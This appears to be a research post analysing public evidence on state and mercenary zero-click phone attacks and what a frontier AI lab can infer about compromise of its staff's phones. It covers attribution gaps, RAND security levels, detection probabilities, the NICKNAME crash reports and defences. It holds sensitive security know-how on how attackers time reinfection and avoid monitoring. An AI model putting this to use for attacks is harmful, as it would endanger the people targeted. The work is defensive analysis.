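On its page, Apple still links such attacks to governments and to the companies that make spyware for them. Apple says it does not name attackers or regions because the attacks are so costly, sophisticated and widespread. That is an odd reason, since none of those things would stop Apple from naming an attacker it had identified.

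Anyone who counts Apple's warnings as evidence of mercenary spyware may now be counting some agency attacks too. Apple's earlier term, "state-sponsored", could cause the opposite error. Apple was still using it in 2021 when it warned Thai activists who turned out to have been hacked with Pegasus, a company's product. Investigators attributed the six clear mercenary campaigns on other evidence, so Apple's wording doesn't affect them.

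### The operation Google shut down

In early 2020, Google's Project Zero, which looks for unknown flaws, and its Threat Analysis Group, which tracks government hackers, found a group of websites that attacked their visitors. According to Google Project Zero (2021), the sites sent visitors to two servers, one with Windows exploits and the other with Android exploits. The attackers used four zero-days, and in some cases they collected dozens of details about a device before deciding whether to go further.

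That October the attackers came back with seven more zero-days, and this time they could attack iPhones. Stone (2021), a Project Zero researcher, reports that when Google fixed the flaw used by one of their Chrome exploits, they switched to a new zero-day. The attackers encrypted the iPhone exploits with temporary keys, so her team had to intercept and rewrite the traffic to recover the exploits. Stone thinks that two operators were working together. Her post doesn't name the operators or their targets.

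About a week later, MIT Technology Review's *Google’s top security teams unilaterally shut down a counterterrorism operation* (2021) reported that the attackers were working for a Western government and that the operation was still active when Google stopped it. Google's teams knew who the hackers and their targets were, but the company had not named either. It had also left out the web domains and important details of the malware, although Project Zero's January series did include a detailed analysis of the code that ran on Android phones after a break-in.

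Some Google employees thought the company should not publicly disclose counterterrorism operations, while others thought it was entitled to publish and that doing so made users safer. The prevailing argument was that other attackers would eventually use the same flaws, so Google should fix them regardless of who was using them now.

A former senior American intelligence official told MIT Technology Review that Western operations can be recognised, even from their code, and that companies should treat hacking done under democratic oversight differently from other hacking. The official also said that some American allies can't quickly rebuild an operation they lose. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, said many of those allies have much weaker oversight than the United States.

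Nobody has publicly identified the government. Pixel Envy's *When Google Burned a U.S.-Allied Counterterrorism Operation* quotes security researcher Michael Coppola describing it as an American ally. It used at least 11 zero-days in less than a year, so it looks like a top-tier agency, though it may have bought some of them.

These attacks also came through websites, so they are zero-click only in the loose sense. Adding this campaign and the two against Uyghur websites to the eleven counted earlier gives vendors a lead of only seven to five over state groups. That comparison is unfair to the states because it leaves out similar website attacks by vendors' clients, but it suggests that the skew toward vendors is strongest for attacks that arrive as messages or calls.

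### Friendly silence and its limits

Google at least published the flaws, but some security companies have a quiet policy of not exposing operations by friendly governments, such as Five Eyes members, according to MIT Technology Review. They may remove the malware from a customer's network without saying so publicly.

*Private-Sector Attribution of Cyber Incidents* (Romanosky and Boudreaux, 2021) likewise found that American threat intelligence companies avoid openly attributing operations to their own government. Romanosky, a former Pentagon official, told MIT Technology Review that the companies "politely move aside". But the evidence is thin. A 2019 post on the blog CyberSecPolitics criticised what appears to be a draft of the same study for relying so heavily on interviews with 15 experts.

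Companies also have a reason to name governments. *Private-Sector Attribution of Cyber Attacks* (Romanosky, 2017) points out that identifying state hackers brings a company prestige, media attention and customers. American companies can gain these benefits by naming China without embarrassing their own government, and they often do. Charrier and colleagues report that Chinese groups have been the most prolific state users of zero-days for nearly a decade. Reluctance to name allies therefore can't explain why nobody has confirmed a Chinese zero-click message attack.

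The argument that top-tier agencies are merely named less often is harder to make for the Five Eyes, because Russian and Chinese investigators have no reason to protect American agencies. Kaspersky exposed Triangulation, the Chinese company Antiy published an older iPhone implant that it attributed to the NSA's hackers, and both countries' governments have accused the NSA directly. MIT Technology Review reports that in 2018 Kaspersky exposed an American-led operation against members of ISIS and al-Qaeda, and that the operators lost their access as a result.

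Still, Russia and China have large security services and a strong motive to expose these attacks, yet they have produced technical evidence of only one clear zero-click campaign. That is some evidence that Five Eyes agencies don't attack Russian and Chinese phones on a huge scale, but it is weaker than it looks, because Kaspersky took years to notice Triangulation on its own employees' phones. Governments may also keep a discovery secret so that they can watch the attacker, copy the exploit or avoid admitting that they lost secrets. And Kaspersky did not name the United States in either case, so even a company outside the Western alliance may publish details of an attack without saying who did it.

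Missing names can't explain why most published campaigns are traced to mercenary spyware. Even if states were behind every case of doubtful attribution among the nine clear ones, mercenary spyware would still lead six to three.

If three to seven agency campaigns were discovered over ten years but deliberately not made public, that would be enough to even the count, depending on how the doubtful cases are classified. MIT Technology Review reports that security companies regularly shut down friendly governments' exploits, so a few such cases are plausible, but most of those exploits may not have involved phones.

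### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Both explanations predict few exposed agency campaigns, so finding another mercenary one won't help to choose between them. Other observations would:

| Observation | If agencies hack fewer phones | If agencies are seldom named |
|---|---|---|
| Operators that Apple and WhatsApp detect but can't link to a vendor | Few | Many |
| Old phone zero-days whose users later become known | Mostly vendors' clients | A substantial share used by agencies |
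| Phone attacks by a state that has lost its access to phone companies | They increase | No particular change |
| Leaked agency records | Phone implants are a small part of collection | Phone implants are common, and some match published but unattributed attacks |

Researchers could start on the second row now by checking Apple's old security notes, which show whether the company already knew attackers were using each flaw that Coruna exploits. If several had been publicly listed as exploited for years with no operator named, other exploited iPhone flaws with no named operator would deserve a second look. But Coruna is only one kit, and it was discovered because it leaked, so it may not be typical of what agencies use.

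Substitution, the third row, would take time to test. American phone companies have been trying to remove Salt Typhoon from their networks, and many of its targets now have good reason to move to encrypted apps. If China had been hacking few phones because it could listen through the carriers, it should now have a stronger reason to hack phones. A rise in attacks on American officials' phones would support substitution, but the public would learn of it only if the people who detect those attacks are willing to publish their findings.

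## What should a frontier AI lab conclude from so few exposed agency campaigns?

A frontier AI lab, which develops the most capable AI models, can't use the public record to conclude much about whether its own employees' phones have been hacked. The record is fair evidence that top-tier agencies don't send zero-click attacks to thousands of people in closely watched communities. But an agency that wanted a lab's secrets might attack only twenty researchers, administrators and executives, and a campaign that small could easily stay hidden. The findings of the lab's own security team are better evidence, provided the team would notice a real attack.

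### What a phone gives away

A lab's most obvious asset is its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Phones don't normally hold weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., RAND, 2024) defines five security levels for AI labs, and the second-lowest includes keeping weights only on servers, never on laptops or other local devices. Weights are also too large to copy quietly through a phone. Uploading one terabyte of weights at 10 megabits per second would take more than nine days.

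An implant on a phone can still help an attacker reach the servers by reading passwords and login codes. China says the NSA got into its time centre's computers this way. A lab can make this harder by requiring a physical security key or a company laptop for every login.

Ideas are easier to steal through a hacked phone than model weights are. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's framework to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. Some of these can be explained in a few sentences. Experts at a RAND workshop thought that even the attention mechanism, the central idea behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. An implant that switches on a phone's microphone during a research meeting could pick up something similar. A stolen technique can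 improve every model the thief builds afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide only one model. The thief needs chips, data and engineers to use the technique, but a state with a top-tier agency is more likely than most to have them.

An agency could also use a hacked phone to recruit or threaten its owner, because messages, photos and location history can reveal debts, an affair, relatives abroad or a grievance against an employer. Anthropic warned investors that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure its employees, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

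### What labs can withstand

RAND pairs each security level with the attackers it should stop. The top three levels are:

| Level | Attackers | Effort on a single operation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders | About 10 experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on a standard operation | About 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
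| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | About 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A full exploit chain for current phones can cost millions of euros, which is too much for a level-3 attacker but affordable for a level-4 one. Renting spyware is cheaper per target. A Pegasus licence at $6.8 million a year costs about $27,000 per target for a client with 250 targets, roughly the average number for NSO's customers in 2022. NSO bars most clients from infecting phones in the United States, which gives American labs some protection, but other vendors may not do the same, and labs also have staff abroad.

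Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat RAND's estimate that the top cyber-capable nations can run more than 100 level-4 operations a year. A lab could therefore face a well-funded attack without being a state's highest priority.

Outsiders can't check how secure a lab is. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an undated forum post, put most labs at security level 2 or 3 and estimated that reaching level 5 could take five years of research and development. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of requirements for level 5, with advice from senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. Their task force wants labs to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029, which suggests labs had not reached it when the draft came out in March 2026.

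RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about data centres that only run finished models, and argues that they could meet level 5 today with proven technology. But their limited connections, fixed software and restricted access would rule out most ordinary uses. They also wouldn't protect what researchers say near their phones.

### What silence is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that a lab thinks there is a 30% chance that a top-tier agency hacked at least one important employee's phone in the past year. The lab has found no sign of an attack, but how reassuring that is depends on how likely it would be to detect one.

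Suppose agencies have hacked 300 of 1,000 labs in this position. If the labs detect 5% of compromises, 15 of the 300 find out. The other 985 labs have found nothing, but agencies have hacked 285 of them, or 29%. If the labs detect 60% of compromises, 180 find out, and agencies have hacked 120 of the remaining 820, or 15%.

In general, if *p* is the initial probability of a compromise and *d* is the share of compromises that the lab detects, the probability after finding nothing is:

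P = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

This assumes that a lab with no compromise never raises a false alarm. The result also depends on the starting estimate:

| Share of compromises detected | Starting at 5% | Starting at 30% | Starting at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% | 29% | 59% |
| 20% | 4.0% | 26% | 55% |
| 60% | 2.1% | 15% | 38% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 4% | 13% |

A lack of public reports is weaker evidence against a compromise than a lab's own lack of detections, because a detected attack may never become public. If a lab would notice 20% of compromises and publish one in four of those, only 5% would become public. A lack of reports from several labs is somewhat stronger evidence. If agencies had hacked ten labs, each with a 5% chance of a public report, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one report, so seeing none would still be unsurprising.

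Repeated checks help only if they can catch different things. If a lab starts with a 30% estimate that it has been compromised all along, and each yearly check has an independent 20% chance of finding the compromise, five clean checks would lower the estimate to 12%. But five checks that look only for known traces of Pegasus could all miss the same agency implant, so the estimate should stay close to 30%.

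### How spies have gone after AI companies

Most publicly known attempts to spy on AI companies did not involve phone exploits. In October 2024 OpenAI disclosed that SweetSpecter, a suspected Chinese group, had posed as a ChatGPT user with a technical problem and emailed malware to OpenAI employees. OpenAI's filters kept the emails out of their work inboxes.

The methods since then have been similarly ordinary. Constantin mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room and quotes Anthropic's statement to investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there. Stan (2026) reported in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* that a group linked to China went after the logins of AI policy experts, with emails that pretended to come from an Anthropic employee and from someone who used to be an official at the White House. The aim was to learn about American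 strategy and regulation, according to Jones (2026) in *State-linked actor targets US AI policy experts in credential phishing campaigns*. The experts' government contacts may therefore have mattered more than their contacts at the labs.

Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said he was 90% sure that Chinese spies worked inside OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026). That is one person's estimate, and it isn't about phones. If he is right, an agency already has a way to overhear meetings without risking exposure of a phone exploit. The experts RAND consulted ranked the recruitment and manipulation of people as the most serious threat to a lab's ideas.

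### Unusual crashes on iPhones

The nearest thing to direct evidence of zero-click attacks on people at AI companies comes from the security company iVerify (2025). In late 2024 and early 2025, it noticed unusual activity on iPhones belonging to people connected with AI companies, political campaigns, media organisations and governments in the United States and the European Union. iVerify used the phones' crash logs to find a flaw, which it named NICKNAME.

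iPhone users can share a name and picture with the people they message. iVerify thinks an attacker could send a rapid series of changes to these details and make "imagent", the process that handles iMessage traffic, use a piece of memory after giving it up. Programmers call this a use-after-free flaw. The owner wouldn't have to do anything, but the attacker would need further exploits to take over the phone.

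iVerify believes that an attacker targeted six phones. Four had crashes that matched NICKNAME, and two showed what it considered clear signs of a successful attack. On some phones, message attachment folders changed and emptied about 20 seconds after a crash, which resembles the clean-up by known spyware, SecurityWeek's *iMessage Zero-Click Attacks Suspected in Targeting of High-Value Individuals* reports. Apple sent a threat notification to a senior EU official about a month after that person's phone crashed. iVerify did not say whether any of the six phones belonged to someone at an AI company.

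Apple denied that anyone had attacked its users this way. Ivan Krstić, its head of security engineering, called NICKNAME a "conventional software bug" that Apple had fixed in iOS 18.3, and said that iVerify had not provided meaningful technical evidence. iVerify claimed only "moderate confidence" in an attack. *iMessage flaw may have allowed for zero-click targeted attacks* (Orr, 2025) reports that iVerify found no malware or implant. The threat notification doesn't prove that anyone exploited NICKNAME, since someone could have attacked the official by another method.

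The rarity of the crashes is weaker evidence than it sounds. Orr writes that they appeared on fewer than 0.002% of nearly 50,000 devices, which would be less than one phone. iVerify's own figures are for the share of crash logs, not of phones.

iVerify also stresses that only very high-value targets had these crashes. How surprising that is depends on whose phones it examined. If half of them belonged to such people, four random crashes would all fall on their phones about 6% of the time. If 80% did, it would happen 41% of the time. "High-value" is also a flexible label that someone can apply after seeing whose phone crashed.

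The suggested link to China is even weaker. All the victims had been targets of Chinese hackers, had business interests that mattered to the Chinese Communist Party, or had campaigned against it. Many prominent people in American politics and technology fit at least one of those descriptions. iVerify called its evidence circumstantial and did not firmly attribute the activity to anyone.

NICKNAME remains a possible attack that has not been established, but a lab that found the same pattern on an employee's phone should take it seriously. If the pattern were twice as likely on a hacked phone as on a clean one, a lab that had put the chance of a hack at 30% should raise it to 46%. Even this weak evidence would change the estimate much more than finding nothing does when detection is poor.

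### A lab compared with Kaspersky

Kaspersky discovered Triangulation on its own employees' phones. Like Kaspersky, a lab has few people whose phones would interest an agency, and it controls the network they use at work. It can therefore monitor each of those phones much more closely than Apple or Citizen Lab can monitor everyone's.

If the chance that each attack exposes the campaign rose from 0.1% to 5%, an agency that attacked 20 employees would face a 64% risk of exposure instead of 2%. For an exploit chain that costs €4 million to replace, the expected loss from attacking one employee would rise from €4,000 to €200,000. The agency would also risk losing access to everyone else it was watching with the same chain.

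An agency might still accept that risk. An attacker in RAND's top class can spend up to $1 billion on a single operation, so €200,000 per phone would deter it only if it had a cheaper way to get the same information or needed the exploit more elsewhere.

Most labs lack Kaspersky's malware specialists and its commercial reason to publish. A lab that finds an implant may worry more about alarming investors and partners. And despite its expertise, Kaspersky took more than a year to notice the attack, so if a lab set up similar monitoring last month and has found nothing, that is only weak evidence that its phones haven't been hacked.

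### Watching traffic and checking phones

Traffic monitoring works best on phones that use the office Wi-Fi. An implant can avoid it by waiting for a mobile connection or the owner's home network. A lab can route a company phone's traffic through its own servers wherever the phone is, but an implant with full control of the phone might get around this. Employees may also refuse to let the lab do the same with their personal phones.

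Restarting phones regularly would force an attacker whose implant exists only in memory to send the exploit again. If an agency reinfected 20 phones every day for 30 days, it would make 600 attacks instead of 20. With a 0.1% chance of exposure per attack, the risk of at least one being exposed would rise from 2% to 45%. The real increase would probably be smaller, since a monitor that misses one attack on a phone may miss the next one for the same reason. An attacker could also make fewer attacks by waiting several days before reinfecting a phone.

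If a lab routinely collects crash logs and backups, examiners can compare them with new attacks as these become known and find infections that happened before the lab knew what to look for, as in the FORCEDENTRY case. At level 3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include periodic deep inspections of devices used for a lab's most sensitive work, with physical disassembly where appropriate, though disassembly won't find a program that disappeared when the phone was switched off.

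Checking many phones also produces false alarms. Suppose a lab checks 1,000 phones, and an agency has hacked three of them. If the check catches 60% of hacked phones and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, it will flag about two hacked phones and ten clean ones. Most alerts will be false, and the lab will need experts who can tell which are real. Checking only a few dozen important employees' phones would produce fewer false alarms, but an agency could instead hack the phone of an employee's partner or assistant.

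### Lockdown Mode and newer iPhones

Lockdown Mode restricts features of messages and web pages that attackers often exploit. Coruna quits when it detects the setting, and Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it also quits during private browsing. We can't tell from the code alone whether Coruna would have failed on such phones or whether its developers were avoiding cautious users.

Lockdown Mode would therefore be worthwhile for a lab's most exposed employees. But Coruna is weak evidence that Lockdown Mode would stop an agency's current tools, because Coruna works only on iOS versions from 2023 or earlier. An agency determined to hack a phone in Lockdown Mode could look for a flaw in the features that stay on. Employees may also turn the setting off if it disrupts their work.

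Apple added another defence, Memory Integrity Enforcement, with the iPhone 17 in 2025. The processor tags blocks of memory and stops a program that tries to use a block with the wrong tag. This should make use-after-free flaws like NICKNAME, and many other memory errors, much harder to exploit. Attackers may need to find more flaws or a rarer kind, which raises the price of an exploit chain.

The protection does not cover every kind of flaw. Charrier and colleagues found that memory-safety errors accounted for roughly 35% of the zero-days exploited in 2025, across all kinds of products. Others were mistakes in a program's logic, which memory tags don't catch. The researchers also saw attackers respond to better phone security by settling for less access. Someone who controls only a messaging app may be able to read its messages without reaching the kernel, and that may be enough to expose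 a lab's research discussions.

### Keeping phones away from the weights

A lab can most reliably protect its weights by ensuring that a hacked phone can't help anyone reach them. Thiergart and colleagues propose a network with no outside connection, so a password stolen from a phone would be useless from outside. The weights would sit in even more isolated enclaves within that network, and a physical limit on how much data can leave each enclave would slow a theft even if every other defence failed.

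They also want two people to authorise critical operations. This protects well against one dishonest employee but less well against phone hacking, since an agency with a working exploit can use it on both people. If each phone had an independent 10% chance of compromise, an attacker would get both 1% of the time. But the chances aren't independent when the same attacker uses the same exploit on both phones, so the figure could be close to 10%.

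Protecting ideas requires more intrusive rules. RAND's framework gradually restricts phones as the security level rises:

| Level | Measures that affect phones |
|---|---|
| 3 | No personal devices for AI research, restricted or no email on phones |
| 4 | Lockdown Mode or similar for phones used in sensitive work, no outside devices in secure research areas |
| 5 | Sensitive work and conversations only in approved secure locations |

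Leaving phones outside a meeting room is easy and keeps them from recording the meeting, but researchers can still discuss the same idea at home or at a conference. The strictest rules would change how a lab works, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several projects. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that security experts mostly agreed on the benefits and drawbacks of such measures but disagreed about whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

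A lab also shouldn't spend so much on phone security that it neglects its other equipment. Charrier and colleagues describe a 2025 campaign in which hackers linked to China installed malware called BRICKSTORM at technology companies and stole intellectual property, potentially including source code. State hackers often get into companies through firewalls and other network devices, which a phone policy doesn't protect.

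### Relying on a home government

Labs are already turning to former intelligence officers for help. According to Constantin, OpenAI has hired from the CIA and has Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, on its board. Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its staff, and its national security advisory council includes a former deputy director of the CIA.

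A government can offer things a lab can't buy, such as classified warnings about a foreign agency's tools. It can also vet employees more thoroughly than a lab can. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet people well enough for level 5 without government help.

The agencies that could warn a lab about iPhone flaws may be exploiting similar flaws themselves. If the NSA knows of one, telling Apple would protect the lab's employees and everyone else, but the NSA would lose a way to hack foreign targets. The US government has a formal process for weighing these interests, and it can decide against disclosure. The leak of Coruna, which an American contractor probably helped build, shows the danger of keeping such flaws secret.

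A government may also withhold a warning to protect its source, so hearing nothing is only weak evidence that a lab is safe. And an agency is unlikely to warn a lab about its own spying on that lab. This matters most to foreign employees, whom American law protects less from American intelligence when they are abroad, and to labs in countries whose allies have strong intelligence agencies.

### Will AI make exploits cheaper to lose?

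Losing an exploit is expensive, which gives agencies a reason to be careful. AI could weaken that reason by making replacements cheaper. If the cost of a new exploit chain fell from €4 million to €400,000, the expected loss from attacking a well-monitored employee would fall from €200,000 to €20,000. An agency could then attack ten times as many people for the same expected loss.

AI also helps defenders. Apple can search its own source code for flaws before it releases an update, whereas most attackers must work from the finished software. Stolen source code narrows that advantage, and Charrier and colleagues warn that hackers could use material from the BRICKSTORM thefts to find new zero-days. The researchers expected that in 2026 AI would speed up both exploit development and the discovery and repair of flaws.

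Faster repairs would hurt long exploit chains most, because fixing a single flaw can break the whole chain. According to RAND research from 2017 that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, an average of 6.9 years passed between an exploit developer's finding a zero-day and an outsider's disclosing it. Assume that each flaw has a constant risk of discovery and that a chain needs four flaws:

| Average life of a flaw | Chance that one flaw lasts a year | Chance that all four do |
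|---|---|---|
| 6.9 years | 87% | 56% |
| 3 years | 72% | 26% |
| 1 year | 37% | 2% |

If AI shortened the average lifespan of an exploit to one year, an agency would have to constantly replace parts of a chain to keep it working. The total cost of access might then rise even if each new exploit were cheaper.

State hackers are using AI. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had stopped a group that used its Claude models in a campaign against more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defence organisations (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*). The activity matched that of APT29, which Western agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers had broken into hotel Wi-Fi providers and redirected travellers to servers they controlled, a technique that could work equally well on researchers at a conference.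 But the case doesn't show that the group used AI to find a phone exploit.

It is hard to predict whether attackers or defenders will gain more, but either outcome could make agencies less cautious. If exploits are easy to replace, losing one matters less. If Apple is likely to fix a flaw within months anyway, an agency gains little by saving the exploit for a better target. More agency campaigns might then come to light simply because agencies were taking more risks.

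Faster repairs protect only the phones that receive them. Charrier and colleagues report that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its widespread exploitation is shrinking, as Chinese groups develop and share exploits more quickly. Attackers can also compare the code before and after an update to work out what Apple fixed, and AI can speed this up. A lab that gives employees two weeks to install an update may need to cut that to a day.
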